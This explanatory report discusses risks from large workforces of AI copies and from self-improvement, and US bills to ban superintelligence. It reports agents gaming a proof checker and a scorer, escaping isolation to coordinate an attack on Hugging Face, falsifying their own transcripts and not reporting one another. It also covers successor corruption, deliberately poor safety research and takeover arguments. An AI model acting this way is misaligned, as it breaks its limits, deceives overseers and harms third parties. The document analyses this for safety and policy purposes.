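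Testing a fresh copy also tells developers little about how a copy will behave after a month of work, when its context is full of things the testers never saw. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* mentions neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's idea that advanced AIs could form "hive minds" in which every copy learns whatever one of them learns. This sharing would make a group more productive, but it could also spread bad habits.

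### How groups of agents have behaved

In a simulated conference that Paglieri and colleagues ran in 2026, agents copied one another's trick for fooling a proof checker. Some agents objected, so a developer may learn about misconduct from the agents themselves, if someone reads their warnings and can act on them. Nobody filled that role in the simulation, and the cheating continued.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a more serious case that caused real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

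Many of these agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. They had also misunderstood the scoring, since as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place the check they were trying to get past.

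The agents organised themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those made while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the "collective". METR judges that the agents together achieved things that none could have done alone. In this case, having more agents seems to have increased what they could do as well as how quickly they did it.

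Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a short summary of the findings titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that one unreleased OpenAI model did most of this, while another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%. The difference fits the idea that a fault in one model can lead hundreds of workers to misbehave in the same way. But it also depends on how many agents ran on each model and how many of them had impossible tasks, so it doesn't measure how much more likely the unreleased model was to misbehave.

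According to Greenblatt, the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They did look for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and over 7% of the transcripts the investigators collected contained false passages. All the false passages the investigators saw were small tests that were easy to notice, but they still weaken any plan to supervise copies by reading their transcripts.

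The agents also didn't report one another. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the case, quotes three agents that considered warning people, and says METR found no evidence that any of them tried. The agents at the simulated conference behaved better, but given the Hugging Face case, a laboratory can't count on some of its copies to report the others.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, criticizes OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover the breach. In two weeks, each copy running at fifty times human speed could do almost two years of work. Three investigators later spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". A million misbehaving copies would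 produce hundreds of times as much material.

### Successors that nobody has tested

A laboratory that only copies its model can keep testing the same parameters for as long as it uses them, but with self-improvement it has only a limited time to test each model before replacing it. If thorough testing and the generation time both take three months, the results arrive as the next model is ready. If the generation time falls to one month, the results are three generations out of date.

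Ord gives four reasons why the self-improvement loop might be extremely dangerous. One is that a single unaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with those its developers intended, could deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it. A model that writes its successor's code and training data has many opportunities to pass on its own aims. Retiring that model would not remove the problem, because the successor would have the same reason to pass those aims on again.

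Ord also expects the loop to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI capabilities may advance faster than safety research, and faster than companies can deliberate or society can respond. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar problem even at the pace of September 2026, saying that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security," according to Common Dreams. AI can do safety research too, but it is often harder to tell whether a model has become safer than whether it has improved at programming.

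Each release would also be a larger step. If progress became ten times as fast and a company released a new model every six months, each model would bring what used to be five years of progress. Society would have to deal with much more powerful systems before it had the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones do. The company could release models more often, but it would then have less time to test each one.

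Finally, the leader would pull away from its rivals. A company three months behind would trail by as much progress as two and a half years brought at the old pace, which Ord thinks makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A large lead might also let the leader pause for careful testing without losing its position, but its competitors would have no way to make it do so.

A large, fast workforce of copies could also outpace safety research and widen the leader's advantage, even if the underlying model never improved. But the copies would not be building a successor that they could corrupt, and testers wouldn't face a sudden jump in what each copy could do.

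### Are human-level copies safer?

Some researchers have hoped to use human-level AI to make later AI safe. OpenAI adopted this plan in 2023, when it set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated researcher for AI alignment, which is the work of giving AI the aims its developers intend. The team would then run it on a vast amount of computing power. (OpenAI disbanded the team the following year.)

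Human-level systems have some advantages for control. An expert can follow the reasoning of a system at about the expert's own level, and so has a fair chance of noticing a bad argument or a dishonest plan. A much more capable system might produce plans that no person could evaluate. Companies also know how to manage human-level workers whom they don't fully trust. A bank, for example, may require two employees to approve a large payment, though this protects the bank much less if both are copies of the same model.

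Copies have already done useful safety research. In the experiment on supervising a stronger model, Anthropic's agents outperformed two human researchers, although their method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A laboratory would still have to trust the copies' work, and a model with harmful goals would have a reason to do safety research badly.

Genewein and colleagues expect human-level AI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. If they are right, it may be less familiar than its name suggests. A system that is an average lawyer and a brilliant hacker may be human-level overall, but no employer has managed a million workers like that.

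Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022) argues that human-level ability, without superintelligence, would be enough for AI to overpower people. By "defeat", he means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside whether it would want to, and argues only that it could if something pointed it towards that goal. He thinks civilisation would be in serious trouble if it faced opponents with human-like skills and a population about as large as humanity's.

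Today's labs are not far from that number. If a human-level model needed no more compute to run than GPT-5 seems to, copies on OpenAI's chips could do as much thinking as 100 million people, by the more generous measure. If that capacity grew tenfold a year, it would match eight billion people in about two years.

The copies would still depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, so their numbers alone wouldn't give them control. People could shut them down if they noticed a problem in time. The members of a population of billions normally want different things and find it hard to act together, so its size alone doesn't make it a threat. Karnofsky's argument is most worrying for copies of a single model, because they could share one bad aim. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner raises a similar worry about a single copy.

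The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for this concern, because hundreds of agents cooperated on something nobody had asked them to do. But they were trying to pass a test, and METR did not find that they were trying to gain power over people. On balance, a fixed human-level model is easier to test than a series of improving ones, but running a few copies of it would be much safer than running very many.

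### Would banning self-improvement prevent superintelligence?

A ban on self-improvement would not prevent superintelligence if running more and faster copies of a human-level AI is enough to produce it. A laboratory with a human-level model and enough chips could start running the copies immediately without breaking the ban. If it had too few chips, growth in hardware and spending at recent rates would still multiply the number of copies it could run by 3.75 each year, without better algorithms. If superintelligence requires a better kind of mind, a ban would delay it, because people would have to find the design without AI's help.

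Banning recursive self-improvement (RSI) has some political support. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that he later told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Bernie Sanders had introduced on 23 September 2026.

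The Act would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's early summary included systems that merely match human performance. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced covers only systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A single human-level copy would not meet the first test, but a million copies might if a court treated them as one system. If Karnofsky is right, a large enough population of copies would meet the second test.

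The bill's list of six "precursor" traits, which "could lead to" superintelligence, makes it much broader. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside a company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

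This part of the bill applies to what a model can do, whatever its owner uses it for. A laboratory whose model could automate AI research would have to give up the model, even if all million copies were working on medicine. The bill would therefore stop many of the most useful workforces of copies. But it sets no limit on the number or speed of copies, so a company could still run as many as it liked of a model with none of the six traits.

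Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw today's leading models. When the sponsors introduced it, they said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The objection is strong if the ban applies to models that can automate only part of the research. But a court might decide that it covers only models that can automate the whole process, and Anthropic has said its models could not yet do that. Because the ban's scope depends on how "automate" is interpreted, a company couldn't easily tell whether its model was legal.

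The Act would also pause work on advanced AI systems, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

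Casar's narrower ban could work in two ways. If it used the Act's first precursor trait, it would ban possession of any model that could automate AI research. If it banned only the activity of using AI to build better AI, companies could keep their models and use them for other work, but someone would have to decide how much AI help counts. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a ban on all help would force the company to change how nearly all its engineers work. A ban on only fully autonomous research would not affect the company's current methods.

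Ord lists less drastic restrictions on self-improvement, which could take the form of laws, industry standards or a company's own rules:

- careful monitoring
- meaningful human control
- limits on how much capabilities can increase each month
- compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels of capability
- bans on some approaches to self-improvement

Monitoring would be the easiest to start with. Genewein and colleagues also consider tracking how much AI research is done by AI a fairly modest measure, and think it could be unusually valuable for forecasting progress and perhaps for steering it. A monthly limit on capability gains would directly address Ord's worry about large jumps, but it would require a reliable measure of capability, which nobody has for systems above human level.

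Companies have made promises of their own. Sanders's office quotes Meta as promising to "stop development" and OpenAI as promising to "halt further development" if they could no longer operate their technology safely. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if they outpaced its safeguards. Sanders's office says none of these companies has taken meaningful steps to honour its promise. All three promises concern new or more capable models, and none limits how many copies of an existing model a company runs.

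Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the company said in November 2026 that it had met, has the same gap because it measures only the pace of AI progress. A company could put a hundred times as many copies to work on drug design or military planning without affecting that pace.

| Measure | Effect on millions of fast copies of an existing model |
|---|---|
| The Act's ban on precursor traits | Bans them if the model has any of the six traits, however few copies there are |
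| The Act's pause on advanced AI | None, if developers may keep running finished models |
| Casar's narrower ban | None if it covers only the activity; bans them if it covers any model able to automate AI research |
| Ord's monthly limits and pauses | None, if they measure the ability of a single copy |
| Company promises to stop development | None |
| Anthropic's threshold | None, unless the copies do AI research |

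### What limits on running models would require

A government that wanted to limit populations of copies would have to regulate how companies run models. A limit on total operations per second would cover both the number of copies and their speed. A limit on the number alone would not be enough, since a company could run fewer copies at higher speed.

That limit would get weaker every year as algorithms improved. If their efficiency kept tripling each year, as it has recently, a company under a fixed limit could run three times as many copies after one year and 243 times as many after five. To keep the number of copies constant, the regulator would have to cut the limit by two thirds each year. A ban on self-improvement would help slow these gains, because AI does a growing share of the research behind them.

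In March 2026, Sanders introduced a separate bill that would restrict the supply of computing power. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under that pause, companies could still have run any number of copies of GPT-4. A moratorium on data centres would slow the growth of every AI workforce, but companies could keep using the chips they have, which at OpenAI may already be enough for millions of copies.

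The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, does address how models are run. According to Common Dreams, it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish guidelines on how organisations can deploy agents safely. The guidelines would be voluntary, so a company could still run as many agents as it liked.

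A regulator would also have to distinguish dangerous uses from ordinary ones. A million copies answering customers' questions can use the same chips, at the same rate, as a million copies working together on one secret project, so a cap on total computing would restrict both. Limiting how many copies may share a goal, a memory or a means of communication would make more sense, but inspectors would need to see what a company's copies are doing, including those it never offers to the public. Companies would also need to keep the copies separate, and OpenAI's agents communicated even though the company meant to isolate them.

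At first, such rules would need to cover only the few companies that can afford a large workforce of copies. But if the cost of a fixed job keeps falling fourfold a year, the $6.5 million worth of tokens used for the Navier–Stokes proof would cost about $6,300 in five years and $6 in ten. Almost anyone could then rent the computing power for a group of 10,000 agents, so inspecting a few data centres would no longer be enough.

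Anyone who steals the parameters of a finished human-level model can also run it without training anything. The thief would need only chips, while self-improvement takes skilled researchers and large experiments. Kokotajlo says security experts at major AI companies have told him that the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated their systems already and could take what it wanted, though this is hearsay. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad. To limit copies as well, those agreements would have to cover the chips that run models, and companies would have to protect the parameters of every human-level model they had trained.
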